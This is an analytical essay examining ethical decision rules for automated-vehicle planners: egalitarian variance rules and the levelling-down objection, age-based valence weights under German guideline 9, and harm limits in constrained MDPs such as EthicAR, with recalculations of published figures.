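When the vehicle holds its speed, pedestrian 1's harm is far above the average, and squaring the difference makes the penalty large. Hitting pedestrian 2 as well raises the average, bringing it closer to pedestrian 1's harm. Pedestrian 1's part of the penalty then falls by half, even though their injury is slightly worse. This reduction is larger than everything the second injury adds.

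This result holds over a wide range of harms to pedestrian 2. If the other three harms keep the values they have when the vehicle holds its speed, any harm to pedestrian 2 up to about 5.0 gives a better score than no harm at all. Sparing pedestrian 2 would score better only if they would otherwise be harmed more than pedestrian 1, whose harm is 4.69.

The choice also depends on who counts as part of the scene. Adding one bystander whom neither action harms lowers the averages and changes the scores to 58.7 for holding speed and 67.6 for speeding up, so the rule no longer selects the action that hits both pedestrians. Counting someone waiting safely on the sidewalk would therefore be enough to keep pedestrian 2 from being hit. De Moura and colleagues define the group as the road users "in the scene" but don't say where the scene ends.

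They remark that the egalitarian policy has worse consequences than the other two in this example, and suggest that replacing variance with another measure might make the policy a compromise between the other two. They don't mention that the action it selects is worse for all four road users than another action in the same table. In 2023, Evans and colleagues kept the variance and added a weight for each road user.

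Their suggested alternative, the absolute distance from the mean, would have fixed this case. Holding speed would score 16.1 and speeding up 22.2. But equal injuries for everyone would still score zero, so the general problem would remain.

### The levelling-down objection

Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, calls this problem the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in at least one way, even if the better-off lose what they have and no one gains. Parfit's examples include a natural disaster that makes everyone as badly off as the worst off, and blinding the sighted without helping the blind. Many people think such changes are not good in any way.

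Most egalitarians reply that equality is only one of the things they value. Larry Temkin, whom Parfit quotes, thinks a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is. But he denies that it would be better to blind everybody, because "Equality is not all that matters." In a separate essay on the objection, Temkin says he is willing to reject it and accept what his view implies.

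This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't defend the 2020 rule. Temkin's position would let someone say that speeding up was better in one respect, but the rule ranks it as the best action overall. Parfit distinguishes Strong Egalitarians from Moderates. Strong Egalitarians think a move towards inequality can make things worse overall even when it harms nobody, while Moderates think the benefits in such cases always outweigh the loss of equality. Only a Strong Egalitarian could accept the rule's choice, and Parfit notes that this view may seem incredible.

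Speeding up may not even make the harms more equal. The standard deviation rises from 1.89 to 2.07. *The Levelling-Down Objection and the additive measure of the badness of inequality* (Gustafsson, 2020) describes Temkin's preferred measure, which adds up the differences in well-being between every pair of people, leaving out those that are the worse-off person's own fault. Applied to the harms here, this measure rises from 14.4 to 17.2. The gap between the most and least harmed person narrows slightly, from 4.69 to 4.48, and the spread is smaller as a proportion of the average harm. But an egalitarian who cared about the absolute differences between people would have no reason to prefer the action that hits both pedestrians.

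Parfit describes another group, deontic egalitarians, who avoid the objection. They oppose unequal treatment but don't regard inequality as bad in itself. They can hold that someone who is worse off has a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim to have others brought down. In the crash, pedestrian 1 might complain that the vehicle singled them out, but it wouldn't follow that they were entitled to have pedestrian 2 injured.

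A lottery would also treat the two pedestrians equally. Parfit mentions lotteries as a fair procedure for goods that can't be divided. If the vehicle had to hit one of two pedestrians and chose at random, each would have the same chance of escaping and only one would be hurt. The 2020 planner can't choose at random, because its policy assigns a single action to each state.

The rule also conflicts with the work of Broome, the philosopher it borrows from. In a note summarising the arguments of his book *Weighing Goods*, Broome says he considers only views that satisfy the principle of personal good, which holds that one distribution is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Holding speed is better for all four road users than speeding up, so every view he considers there would rank it higher.

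Broome's chapter on equality, which de Moura and colleagues cite, offers one way to soften this. Parfit points out that it takes a different view of whether inequality is bad for the people who suffer it. If being singled out is itself a harm, pedestrian 1 might be better off in one way when someone else is hit too. But the planner's harm figure includes only injury, so this defence would need a term for unfairness, which nobody has written. It would also have to justify giving pedestrian 2 a 4.60-point injury to reduce that unfairness.

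Parfit's own alternative is the Priority View, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, regardless of how anyone else is doing. A simple version for the planner would square each harm before adding, so that a severe injury counted for more than several slight ones. Holding speed would then score 22.7 and speeding up 46.1. This kind of rule can never select an action that is worse for everyone, because raising anybody's harm always raises the total. (It treats harm in the crash as a measure of how badly off people are, which assumes that they were equally well off beforehand.)

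*A five-step ethical decision-making model for self-driving vehicles* (Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge) combines inequality and total risk in its final step. The car calculates the two separately, weights each, and selects the trajectory with the lowest combined value. Equal injuries no longer get a perfect score, because the total also counts. If the standard deviation is used to measure inequality, the car would not choose to speed up under any weights, because speeding up is worse on both measures.

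A weighted sum can still level down if inequality has too much weight. Suppose one action gives two people harms of 5 and 0, and another gives them 5 and 5. The total rises from 5 to 10 and the standard deviation falls from 2.5 to 0. If inequality has more than twice the weight of the total, the car injures the second person for no benefit to the first.

Gustafsson uses this sort of case to set an upper limit on how much inequality can matter. With the pairwise measure, the limit gets stricter as the group grows. If one person is a point better off than everyone else in a group of 11, there are ten unequal pairs. Inequality must then have less than a tenth of the weight of well-being, or levelling that person down would not count as worse. In a large enough group, inequality can have almost no weight. Measures based on the average difference between people avoid this, so they would be the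 safer choice for a planner that may have to count two people at one junction and thirty at the next.

### Spreading harm under the contractarian rule

The contractarian rule has some of the same problem, because its first step considers only how equal the harms are. For a crash with the other car that gives the automated vehicle a harm of 3.64, the other car 6.94 and the pedestrians nothing, the standard deviation is 2.89. If the same crash also injured both pedestrians by 5 points each, the standard deviation would fall to 1.18, lower than for any action in the contractarian table, and the rule would take this more harmful crash as its starting point.

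The published choice shows a weaker form of this. If the other three harms stay at their published values, any harm to pedestrian 2 above zero and below about 3.66 gives a lower standard deviation than no harm, with a minimum of 1.57 at a harm of 1.83. The pedestrian's actual expected harm is 4.00, just above that range. Sparing them would have lowered the standard deviation from 1.83 to 1.76, so the rule would have ranked an action that did so higher, had one been listed. The published action was selected because the alternatives concentrate so much harm on the other car.

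The second step can partly correct the first. If the rule had started from the egalitarian choice of speeding up, it would have moved to holding speed, which lowers pedestrian 1's harm without raising anyone else's. But the second step changes the action only if that lowers the largest harm. Suppose there are only two pedestrians, and pedestrian 1 suffers a harm of 4 whatever the vehicle does, while pedestrian 2 suffers either 4 or nothing. The first step selects the action that hits both, because their harms are then equal. The second step keeps that action, because the largest harm is 4 either way. A designer could fix this by breaking ties in favour of the next most harmed person, but the 2020 rule does not do this.

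Evans and colleagues dropped the standard deviation from the contractarian rule in 2023 and replaced it with restrictions that include a danger threshold.

### One emergency, three sets of harms

De Moura and colleagues say that the vehicle is in the same state for all the policies they tested. If so, the same first action should lead to the same expected harms, but it doesn't. These are the published figures for slowing down and turning away.

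| Rule being tested | Automated vehicle | Pedestrian 1 | Other car | Pedestrian 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractarian | 3.64 | 0 | 6.94 | 0 |
| Utilitarian | 0.364 | 3.90 | 0.694 | 0 |
| Egalitarian | 3.77 | 3.34 | 7.20 | 0 |

This action leads to a crash with the other car under the contractarian rule, and most likely to a crash with pedestrian 1 under the utilitarian rule. Under the egalitarian rule, both crashes seem to happen.

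The paper doesn't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the planner passes harm from later dilemma situations back to earlier states. After slowing down and turning away, the vehicle may face another choice between bad options. Each rule would settle that choice differently, so the planner would pass back different harms.

This explanation doesn't obviously work for the contractarian rule. Given a choice between hitting pedestrian 1 at 4.3 m/s and crashing into the other car, the rule would also select hitting the pedestrian, because the standard deviation is 1.88 for the pedestrian and 2.89 for the car. Either the later state offered different options or the starting states weren't quite identical.

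The discrepancy affects what the simulation can show about the rules. A fairer comparison applies all three rules to each published set of harms. The results below are recalculated from the listed actions, and the vehicle turns away in every case.

| Set of harms | Contractarian rule selects | Utilitarian rule selects | Egalitarian rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the contractarian table | Hold speed | Hold speed | Hold speed |
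| From the utilitarian table | Slow down | Slow down | Slow down |
| From the egalitarian table | Hold speed | Hold speed | Speed up |

Given the same harms, the contractarian and utilitarian rules always select the same manoeuvre. Their different impact speeds, 4 and 3.1 m/s, must therefore come from whatever made the harms differ. If that was the back-projection, the moral theories did influence the result, but through choices in later states that de Moura and colleagues didn't publish. The only remaining difference in the table is that the egalitarian rule selects speeding up and hitting both pedestrians.

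## Giving some road users more weight than others

The three rules of 2020 count a given amount of harm the same, whoever suffers it. Ethical Valence Theory, from the companion paper by Evans and colleagues, lets a designer treat road users differently. Its first version ranks them, and the 2023 revision turns the rank into a number that multiplies costs in the reward and harms in the decision rules.

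### Claims, valences and profiles

In this theory, every road user has a claim to safety, which grows with how badly a collision would injure them. Claims are meant to capture what morality requires. Every road user also has an ethical valence, which depends on who they are and is meant to capture what the public will accept. A moral profile is the rule that settles conflicts between claims and valences.

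Evans and colleagues want to combine moral theory with public opinion because a car that followed only a moral theory might fail to account for its passenger's expectation that it will protect her family, and one that followed only public opinion would reproduce people's prejudices.

Their example has six categories, from A (highest) to F:

| Category | Age | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0–18 | On foot |
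| B | 65 and over | On foot |
| C | 0–18 | In a vehicle |
| D | 65 and over | In a vehicle |
| E | 18–65 | On foot |
| F | 18–65 | In a vehicle |

The ranking reflects studies suggesting that Western societies prefer to spare the young and the vulnerable. Age often matters more than exposure, so a 70-year-old in a car outranks a 40-year-old on foot, even though the pedestrian is less protected. The planner ranks a group by how many high-ranking members it has, so a car carrying a child and a pensioner (C, D) outranks one carrying a child and two adults (C, F, F).

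The paper gives two profiles. Under risk-averse altruism, the car protects the road user with the highest valence as long as the risk to its own passengers is not severe. Under threshold egoism, it protects its own passengers as long as the risk to anyone with a higher valence is not severe. A risk is severe if it is above the paper's injury thresholds (25 km/h for a pedestrian, 28 km/h for a frontal crash).

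Evans and colleagues apply both profiles to the emergency in which the automated vehicle must hit a small car, a pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian is a child (A), the small car carries a child and a pensioner (C, D), and the automated vehicle carries a child and two adults (C, F, F).

| Speed of the automated vehicle | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | Hits the child | Hits the wall |
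| 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) | Hits the wall | Hits the child |

At 54 km/h, every possible collision is above its threshold. The altruistic profile then switches to protecting the car's own passengers, so the car hits the child, which harms them least. The egoistic profile stops putting the passengers first because the child and the people in the small car are at severe risk, so the car hits the wall to spare them. At 27 km/h, hitting the wall or the child is no longer severe, so the altruistic profile protects the others and the egoistic profile protects the passengers.

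Evans and colleagues accept that switching entirely from one party's harm to another's may seem extreme, and that many compromises are possible. The thresholds also make the result sensitive to details that have little to do with anyone's injuries. Suppose the pedestrian is 30 instead of a child. She drops from A to E, below the automated vehicle, so a severe risk to her no longer restrains the egoistic profile. At 54 km/h, the car would now hit her instead of the wall. (This variation is not in the paper, and it assumes that the planner judges severity by the intended collision.)

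In another recalculation, the planner compares the thresholds with the change in the automated vehicle's own velocity instead of the closing speed. Hitting the small car at 27 km/h would then not count as severe for its passengers, and the child on foot would have the same expected harm, 0.56, whether the vehicle hit the small car or the wall. The paper's rule for such ties favours the automated vehicle's passengers, whose expected harm is 4.08 with the small car and 4.86 with the wall. Under the altruistic profile, the vehicle would therefore hit the small car, which has a child and a pensioner in it, despite an expected harm of 9.76 to that car. This profile counts only the top-ranked road user and the automated vehicle's passengers, so it does not protect whoever is ranked second.

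### How the weights change ordinary driving

In the 2020 paper, valences matter only in a dilemma situation. Evans and colleagues changed this in 2023 by putting a weight, wᵢ, into the ordinary reward:

s_conseq = s_traf + Σᵢ wᵢ · s_prox,ᵢ

cost of hitting road user i = wᵢ · c_col

The weight depends only on how the valence of road user i compares with that of the car's passengers. It goes up if i ranks higher, making the car slow down or keep further away, and goes down if the passengers rank higher.

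A higher weight could benefit pedestrians by giving them more room on every journey. But with the age categories above, the amount of room would also depend on who is in the car. An adult pedestrian (E) outranks a driver who is alone (F), so her weight is above 1. If the driver picks up a child from school (C), the car outranks the pedestrian, so her weight falls below 1 and the car would pass closer to her.

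In the 2020 reward, the penalty for one transition too close to someone is 10 points, and the penalty for speeding in the opposite lane throughout a four-step plan is 8. By a rough calculation, if that person's weight were below 0.8, the planner would pass too close to them rather than speed in the opposite lane.

Raising one road user's weight can also shift risk to another. In the two-step example at the start, the car swerves towards the oncoming vehicle instead of braking if the pedestrian's weight is above about 1.5.

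The weighted collision cost still doesn't depend on how hard the car hits. The equation also has no weight for hitting a wall, which isn't a road user, even though the crash could badly hurt the passengers.

### Fitting the weights

The 2023 chapter also adds weights to the utilitarian and egalitarian rules:

utilitarian: argminₐ Σᵢ wᵢ · hᵢ(a)

egalitarian: argminₐ Σᵢ wᵢ · varᵢ(a) · hᵢ(a)

In the contractarian approach, valences also affect which harm the planner reduces first, particularly when it can't bring everyone below the danger threshold.

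Adding up weighted harms departs from the original theory. In 2020, Evans and colleagues adopted a restriction from contractualist philosophy against adding up different people's claims, so the car was to consider each person's claim separately. In the weighted sum, enough small harms to low-ranked people can outweigh a severe harm to the person with the highest valence.

Evans and colleagues propose setting the numbers in stages. Society's views about what is acceptable determine the valences, which designers do not fit. Designers then choose a function that turns valences into weights and fit it to specially selected dilemmas. Standards could state which collisions to allow or forbid in each road environment. Designers can fit the remaining parameters, such as the weights for progress and lane position, to driving datasets, alternating with the ethical parameters so that the ethical constraints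 continue to hold.

It matters whether the penalties are weighted before or after the reward is fitted to human driving, because the planner's choice depends only on the relative sizes of the penalties and rewards. Doubling the penalty for getting close to a pedestrian has little effect if a later fit also doubles the reward for progress.

For the dilemma rules, the chapter suggests agreeing on the desired result in a set of standard cases and then searching for weights that produce it. But a desired result usually sets only a minimum or a maximum for a weight. For example, if a standard required the car in the 2020 simulation to hit the other car instead of the pedestrian, any pedestrian weight above about 2.4 would work under the utilitarian rule with every vulnerability constant at 1, so 3 and 300 would both pass. In the ordinary reward, however, a weight of 3 would make the car cautious,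 while 300 might make it hardly move when anyone is nearby.

The chapter uses different symbols for the weights in the reward and those in the decision rules, and does not specify whether their values are the same. If they are, weights derived from a few hypothetical crashes would also determine how the car drives every day. Otherwise, the designers need another source for the everyday weights.

### A value judgement inside a physical constant

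Harm is the vulnerability constant times delta-v. If the constant is fixed for each road user, the weighted utilitarian rule becomes

argminₐ Σᵢ (wᵢ · cᵢ) · expected delta-vᵢ(a)

The weight wᵢ is a judgement about whose safety matters more. The constant cᵢ is supposed to be a fact about how easily a person gets hurt. The rule multiplies them, so its choice depends only on their product. This table applies it to the 2020 simulation, with both numbers set to 1 for people in cars. (The calculation is not in either paper.)

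| Pedestrian's weight | Pedestrian's vulnerability constant | Product | Whom the car is expected to hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Pedestrian |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Pedestrian |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Pedestrian |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | Other car |

The last row shows the effect of counting vulnerability twice. A designer might give pedestrians a constant of 2 because they are easier to injure, and a colleague might give them a weight of 2 for the same reason. The manoeuvre changes only when both numbers are applied. The 2023 chapter makes this mistake easy because it lists relative vulnerability among the factors that valences should reflect, although the harm figure already includes it.

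Someone could defend the extra weight as a deliberate priority for pedestrians, who have no protection and impose little risk on others. That is reasonable, but it is a moral position, and the designer would have to state it as one.

The two numbers can also cancel each other out. Evans and colleagues observe that some cultures value the elderly more and others the young, and that valences would follow local opinion. They also warn that age can affect both the claim and the valence. Suppose an older pedestrian is twice as easy to injure, which gives a constant of 2, and local opinion gives her a weight of 0.5. The product is 1, the same as for a younger adult with a weight and constant of 1. Her lower weight has offset her greater fragility, but someone who saw only the product might think the planner was treating everyone equally.

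A constant can therefore hide a value judgement even when every weight is 1. The 2020 planner used a constant of 1 for everyone. If pedestrians are really twice as easy to injure as people in cars, it made the same choices as it would have with the correct constant and a weight of one half for pedestrians' injuries. De Moura and colleagues probably didn't intend this.

Fitting can't separate the two numbers either, because the desired results determine at most their product. If the constant varies with delta-v, as in the companion paper, fitting could in principle distinguish it from a fixed weight. But at low speeds that constant stays close to 1, so there would be little variation to use. It is safer to set the constants from injury data and publish them before choosing the weights.

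In the egalitarian rule, harm also enters the measure of inequality, so the vulnerability constant can affect the score more than a person's weight does. If only one person is hurt, doubling that person's weight doubles the score, while doubling the vulnerability constant multiplies it by eight, because the score grows with the cube of the harm. A modest disagreement about injury data could then change the score more than a large one about whose safety deserves priority.

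Multiplying valence by harm combines two quantities that the 2020 ranking kept separate. In that ranking, valence determined whose harm to minimise, and harm measured the injury. Evans and colleagues also recommended separating moral claims from social acceptability at every stage of the design.

### Which traits may count

In 2020, Evans and colleagues did not themselves restrict the criteria for valences. Their possible criteria included age, gender, height, profession, socio-economic level, and whether someone is wearing a helmet or pushing a stroller. They expected most choices to be controversial and noted that ethical and legal rules might allow very few of them.

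The 2023 chapter is more cautious. Evans and colleagues distinguish valences from a person's "popularity" in society, which they think the Moral Machine experiment arguably measured. That experiment was an online survey that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare. Valences, according to the chapter, are meant to properly account for factors such as vulnerability, fairness and liability. But the same passage lists age groups and genders as possible criteria. Gender is hard to connect with fairness or liability in a crash, and if it affects vulnerability, it belongs in the harm figure rather than the valence.

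Germany has the best-known rule against such criteria. It comes from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which was appointed by the transport minister and chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. Rule 9 of the commission's twenty ethical rules, often called guideline 9, strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)" in unavoidable accidents. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but those involved in creating mobility risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

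Both profiles in the worked case break the first part of the rule because they rank people by age. Under each profile, the car also hits the child at one of the two speeds, which may break the last part. That depends on whether a child in the road counts as "non-involved", a term the rule does not define. Someone on the sidewalk clearly qualifies, but a pedestrian crossing in front of traffic is less clearly non-involved.

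The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving based its position partly on a 2006 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. It thought programming a car differed in one way, because nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be. A program that minimises the number of victims could therefore be justified if it lowers the risk to every road user equally, since it would have been in the interest even of those it later harms. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination.

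Age weights fail that test, because they lower a child's risk by raising an adult's. A defender could reply that everyone is young once, so everyone benefits over a lifetime. This argument works better for age than for gender or profession, which don't change in the same way for everyone. Even for age, it doesn't cover today's adults, who would bear the extra risk without having been protected as children.

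The commission still refused to allow one life to be offset against another, even in an emergency. It could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many it can save.

German law has since adopted part of this position. According to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, the country's 2021 act on autonomous driving requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If harm to human life is unavoidable, the system must not weight lives further by personal characteristics. The six age-based categories would therefore seem unlawful in such a system.

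Hölzer reviews a 2025 book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who want public preferences to inform the regulation of automated cars. Where moral theory and public opinion leave the answer unclear, they would use human rights as a tie-breaker. On age, for example, a utilitarian would favour the young, a Kantian would forbid the distinction, and survey results conflict. Paulo and Kirchmair therefore reject using age, based on the right to non-discrimination. Hölzer doubts that this adds a new moral reason, since some of the theories already prohibit discrimination, but he finds it useful for filtering opinion polls.

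A planner that takes its valences from public opinion would get different ones depending on whether the survey offered equal treatment as an answer. Evans and colleagues cite the Moral Machine for their ranking, and its participants had to choose a side. A smaller study by Bigman and Gray added the option of treating both sides equally. Hölzer reports that 61.1% of its participants then preferred to treat people of all ages equally. For social status, the share who favoured high-status people fell from 79.7% to 12.7%.

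Evans and colleagues write that the car's object-classification software can detect features such as age and gender. Hölzer, who works on automated driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz, objects that current systems cannot do this reliably and cannot always count the people present. His employer has an interest in simpler rules, but the limits he describes are plausible. Under the six categories, a car that mistook a short adult for a child would move her from E to A.

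Equal weights would not guarantee equal treatment either. Hölzer points out that children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small, and that training data may under-represent some groups. To find and correct such errors, developers have to label people by category and test how well the system detects each group. This would mean recording some of the personal features that should not affect how people are treated.

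Valence based on the type of road user is one of two kinds that might survive these objections. Evans and colleagues suggest that ranking pedestrians and cyclists by vulnerability could satisfy the German rule. This seems right, since being on foot is a circumstance and not a feature of the person. But the harm figure is already supposed to measure vulnerability, so the valence with the best chance of being lawful is also the most likely to count vulnerability twice.

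The other kind is based on conduct. In Bigman and Gray's study, 53.1% of participants preferred to spare people who followed the rules, even when they could choose to treat everyone equally. This preference also fits the German protection for people who did not create the risk. However, *According to Whose Morals?* (2025), an article from legal theory and vehicle engineering, argues that a car's sensors cannot consistently identify who is responsible for a dangerous situation. Weighting by conduct could also give less protection to a child who runs into the road after a ball, because the child has broken the rules.

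### Who answers for the weights

Evans and colleagues titled their 2023 chapter *Automated Driving Without Ethics* because they deny that a machine can make an ethical decision. They argue that a computer manipulates symbols without knowing what they mean, so it can label an image "cat" without knowing anything about real cats. They also argue that values such as dignity are not computable, and that human moral judgement draws on history, education and context missing from the machine's data.

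They illustrate this with a coffee machine that decides by itself whom to serve, and always serves young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or gender, yet people can still see its behaviour as discriminatory. The example is awkward for Ethical Valence Theory, because age and gender are also possible criteria for valences. If a survey showed that most customers approved of the machine's behaviour, that would not make it fair.

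Evans and colleagues place the moral agency with the designers, manufacturers and other stakeholders. That conclusion is sound whatever one thinks about machine understanding, because someone chose the weight, or the method that produced it, before the car left the factory. They don't divide responsibility among these groups, and their fitting procedure makes that difficult. Survey participants express preferences, a standards body selects the dilemmas, engineers choose a function, and software calculates the weights. A cyclist may end up with a weight of 0.7 without anyone in this process having decided on that value.

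Evans and colleagues want their 2020 paper to help legislators and regulators assess automated driving. In a footnote, they call it a "what if" study and explain that the profiles are not prescriptions.

France's national committee for digital ethics (CNPEN) takes a similar view of the machine in *Ethical Issues Regarding "Autonomous Vehicles"* (2021), which holds that the designer's algorithms determine what the vehicle does and that this doesn't make it a moral agent. The report treats the criteria for telling people apart as an ethical issue separate from the method for selecting an action. This separation is useful because a designer can defend using a weighted sum in general and still be unable to defend a particular weight. The committee made no recommendation on dilemmas, but one of its options was to write explicit rules and put them into legislation. Another was to let the car choose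 at random so that people would stop attributing morality to it, although the designer would still have decided to give everyone involved the same chance.

Rule 10 of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving shifts accountability from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and the bodies that make infrastructure, policy and legal decisions. The commission compares collision-avoidance systems to airbags. A death caused by a faulty airbag is still a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything reasonably expected of it to minimise the risk. The comparison does not fit valence weights well, because a car that hits a low-weighted road user to spare a high-weighted one has worked as designed, unlike a faulty airbag.

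*According to Whose Morals?* argues that letting engineers at private companies make these choices creates a "democratic deficit". Ordinary drivers face the same dangers as the people around them, but a company does not, and it can lobby for its own interests. The article therefore argues that legislators should set at least the basic principles, although it predicts that politicians will avoid deciding whom a car should kill. It also predicts that legal systems based on equal dignity will restrict what the software may do without telling it whom to hit.

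According to the article, the European Union's AI Act will not fill this gap, because it regulates procedure and leaves the moral content open. It would require manufacturers to keep the parameters that influence the car's decisions, so that independent experts can reconstruct those decisions after a crash. For a planner with valences, that record would have to list the weights and the vulnerability constants separately. If it listed only the two multiplied together, an investigator could not tell whether the car hit someone because of injury data or because a designer had decided that this person's safety mattered less.

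## Treating harm as a limit instead of a price

A large enough gain elsewhere in the reward can outweigh a road user's injury, however much weight the designer gives the injury. A limit is meant to prevent this by making the planner reject any option that exceeds it, however much time the option saves, and pick the best of the rest. Designers have set limits on single actions in an emergency, on each planned trajectory, and on the average over many drives, and these give road users quite different protection.

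### Restrictions in a dilemma

In 2023, Evans and colleagues added restrictions to the contractarian rule for dilemma situations. The car must obey the traffic code and must not endanger people who are not involved. Within those limits, it minimises the largest harm while keeping everyone else's harm below a danger threshold.

This rule doesn't reward spreading harm equally, so injuring a second person can't make an action rate better, as it could in 2020. But the second injury may not make the action rate worse either. With a threshold of 2, an action that causes two people harms of 4 and 1.9 rates the same as one that causes them harms of 4 and 0.

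The threshold can also decide whom the car hits. Take two actions from the contractarian results in the forced dilemma of 2020, and ignore the traffic code and the question of who is involved. Holding speed and turning away gives the pedestrians expected harms of 4.38 and 4.00. Slowing down and turning the other way gives the other car 6.76 and the automated vehicle 3.49. (Applying the 2023 rule to these figures is a recalculation, not something the chapter does.)

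| Danger threshold | Actions that pass | Whom the vehicle is expected to hit |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4.00 | Both | The pedestrians |
| Between 3.49 and 4.00 | Turning the other way | The other car |
| Below 3.49 | Neither | The rule gives no answer |

Lowering the threshold from 4.1 to 3.9 protects the second pedestrian but raises the largest harm in the scene from 4.38 to 6.76. Tightening the limit for most people can therefore leave one person more badly injured.

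The other two restrictions are hard to apply to this emergency. The automated vehicle is already in the opposite lane, and at 4 m/s it can't get back to its own lane within one half-second action, so no action fully complies with the traffic code. If the pedestrians count as uninvolved, the vehicle must not hit them, but the oncoming driver is in the correct lane and has at least as good a claim to be uninvolved. Unless the restrictions have an order of priority, they can rule out every action.

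### How a limit becomes a price

A constrained MDP applies a limit to the whole policy. To an ordinary MDP it adds a cost function C and a limit η. As Li and Okhrin set it out, the planner has to

maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η,  where D(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

J(π) is the expected total discounted reward under policy π, and D(π) is the expected total discounted cost. Lost time reduces J but does not affect D, so saving time cannot make up for exceeding the limit on D.

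A common way to solve the problem turns the limit back into a price, called the Lagrange multiplier and written λ:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of  J(π) − λ · (D(π) − η)

For any given λ, this is an ordinary MDP in which each unit of harm subtracts λ points from the reward. The algorithm raises λ while the policy's harm is above the limit and lowers it while the harm is below the limit, but never below zero.

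In the two-step example with the pedestrian and the oncoming vehicle, braking first is worth −14.9 points and has a 0.09 chance of hitting the pedestrian, while swerving first is worth −19.1 points and has a 0.01 chance. Suppose the limit on that chance is 0.05, and each update changes λ by 1,000 times the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit.

With λ at 0, the car brakes and exceeds the harm limit by 0.04, so λ rises to 40. The two manoeuvres have equal value only when λ is 52.5, so the car still brakes and λ rises to 80. The car then swerves, which puts it 0.04 below the limit, and λ falls back to 40. From then on, the car alternates between braking and swerving.

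This alternation is close to the true solution. If the car chooses between the manoeuvres at random with equal probability, the pedestrian's chance of being hit is exactly 0.05 and the expected reward is −17.0, better than the −19.1 from always swerving. Unlike the 2020 planner, a constrained MDP may need a policy that chooses at random. The limit then holds on average across pedestrians, though half of them meet a car that has chosen the riskier manoeuvre.

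At the balancing price of 52.5, the total penalty for hitting the pedestrian is 152.5 points, the same as giving her a weight of about 1.5 in the reward. A limit and a price can therefore lead to the same driving, but the designer chooses a different number in each case. A designer who sets a price decides how much time an injury is worth and finds out later how many injuries result, while one who sets a limit chooses the amount of risk and lets the algorithm calculate the price. A limit is easier to discuss in public, provided it is in units people understand.

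Someone still has to choose the limit. Li, Yuan and colleagues use a constrained MDP for merging into traffic and set its cost limits according to users' risk preferences, so that the policy is neither too cautious nor too aggressive for them. Passengers can reasonably decide how much risk to accept for themselves, but in a merge the driver behind also bears some of the risk and has no say in the limit.

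### How EthicAR estimates risk

EthicAR, the agent trained on recorded traffic, uses a constrained MDP with a detailed cost for harm. It chooses a speed, a sideways position and a planning time of up to two seconds. Separate software turns these into a smooth path and follows it.

To calculate the cost, Li and Okhrin need the chance that the planned path leads to a collision. For each tenth of a second, they predict where each road user will probably be and how uncertain that position is. They then check whether the outline of the car would overlap the outline of the road user at the predicted position. If it would not, the collision probability is zero. If it would, the probability is

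P = exp(−D² / 2)

D is the distance between the car's planned position and the predicted position, divided by the uncertainty of the prediction. (The paper writes this as the tail of a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, which is the same thing. The simple description of D applies when the uncertainty is equal in every direction.)

The overlap check saves computing time, but it removes the cases where uncertainty matters most. If the car is predicted to miss a cyclist by ten centimetres, the calculated collision probability is zero, even if the cyclist's position is uncertain by a metre.

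When the outlines do overlap, the formula errs the other way. If the two positions are 1 metre apart, P is 0.14 with an uncertainty of 0.5 metres, 0.61 with 1 metre, and 0.88 with 2 metres. A real collision probability would eventually fall as the possible positions spread over a wider area, but P keeps approaching 1, so it is better understood as a warning score than as a frequency of crashes.

Multiplying this probability by the logistic estimate of harm gives the risk to a road user, so the risk cannot exceed the harm. Some of the published risks are surprisingly high, such as the 0.7 that an agent trained without the cost reaches in one left turn. With speeds in metres per second, the published coefficients give a harm of only 0.37 for a head-on collision between two cars of equal mass, each travelling at the simulation's speed limit of 22 m/s. The function may therefore take speed in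 a different unit, such as kilometres per hour. If so, any injury estimate that uses these coefficients with metres per second is too low.

### A cost that falls when someone's risk rises

EthicAR's cost adds three terms, which Li and Okhrin took from Geisslinger and colleagues:

cost = w_B · (average risk) + w_E · (average difference in risk between pairs of road users) + w_M · (largest harm)^γ

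The average-risk term is utilitarian. The equality term is included because the average can be low even when one person faces a very high risk. The last term, which Geisslinger and colleagues trace to Rawls, concerns the person who could be hurt worst. Its exponent γ is at least 1 and is unrelated to the discount factor.

Consider only two road users, with risks R₁ and R₂, where R₁ is higher, and leave out the largest harm. The cost is

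w_B · (R₁ + R₂)/2 + w_E · (R₁ − R₂)

If R₂, the safer person's risk, rises by a small amount, the average-risk term grows by w_B/2 times that amount and the equality term shrinks by w_E times that amount. Increasing the safer person's risk therefore lowers the total whenever w_E is more than half of w_B. Li and Okhrin set all three weights to 3.33, so w_E is twice this threshold.

| | Higher risk | Lower risk | Average | Difference | Cost |
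|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| After | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.33 |

The second person's risk is now five times as high and nobody else is safer, yet the cost has fallen by 29%. The levelling-down problem therefore also occurs in a planner that adds inequality to total risk instead of multiplying the two. This test and the figures in the table are calculations from the published formula.

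The threshold of one half applies to the safest person in a group of any size. With equal weights, raising the risk of anyone in roughly the safest quarter of a large group also lowers the cost. A crowd on the sidewalk whose risks are near zero would be in that quarter.

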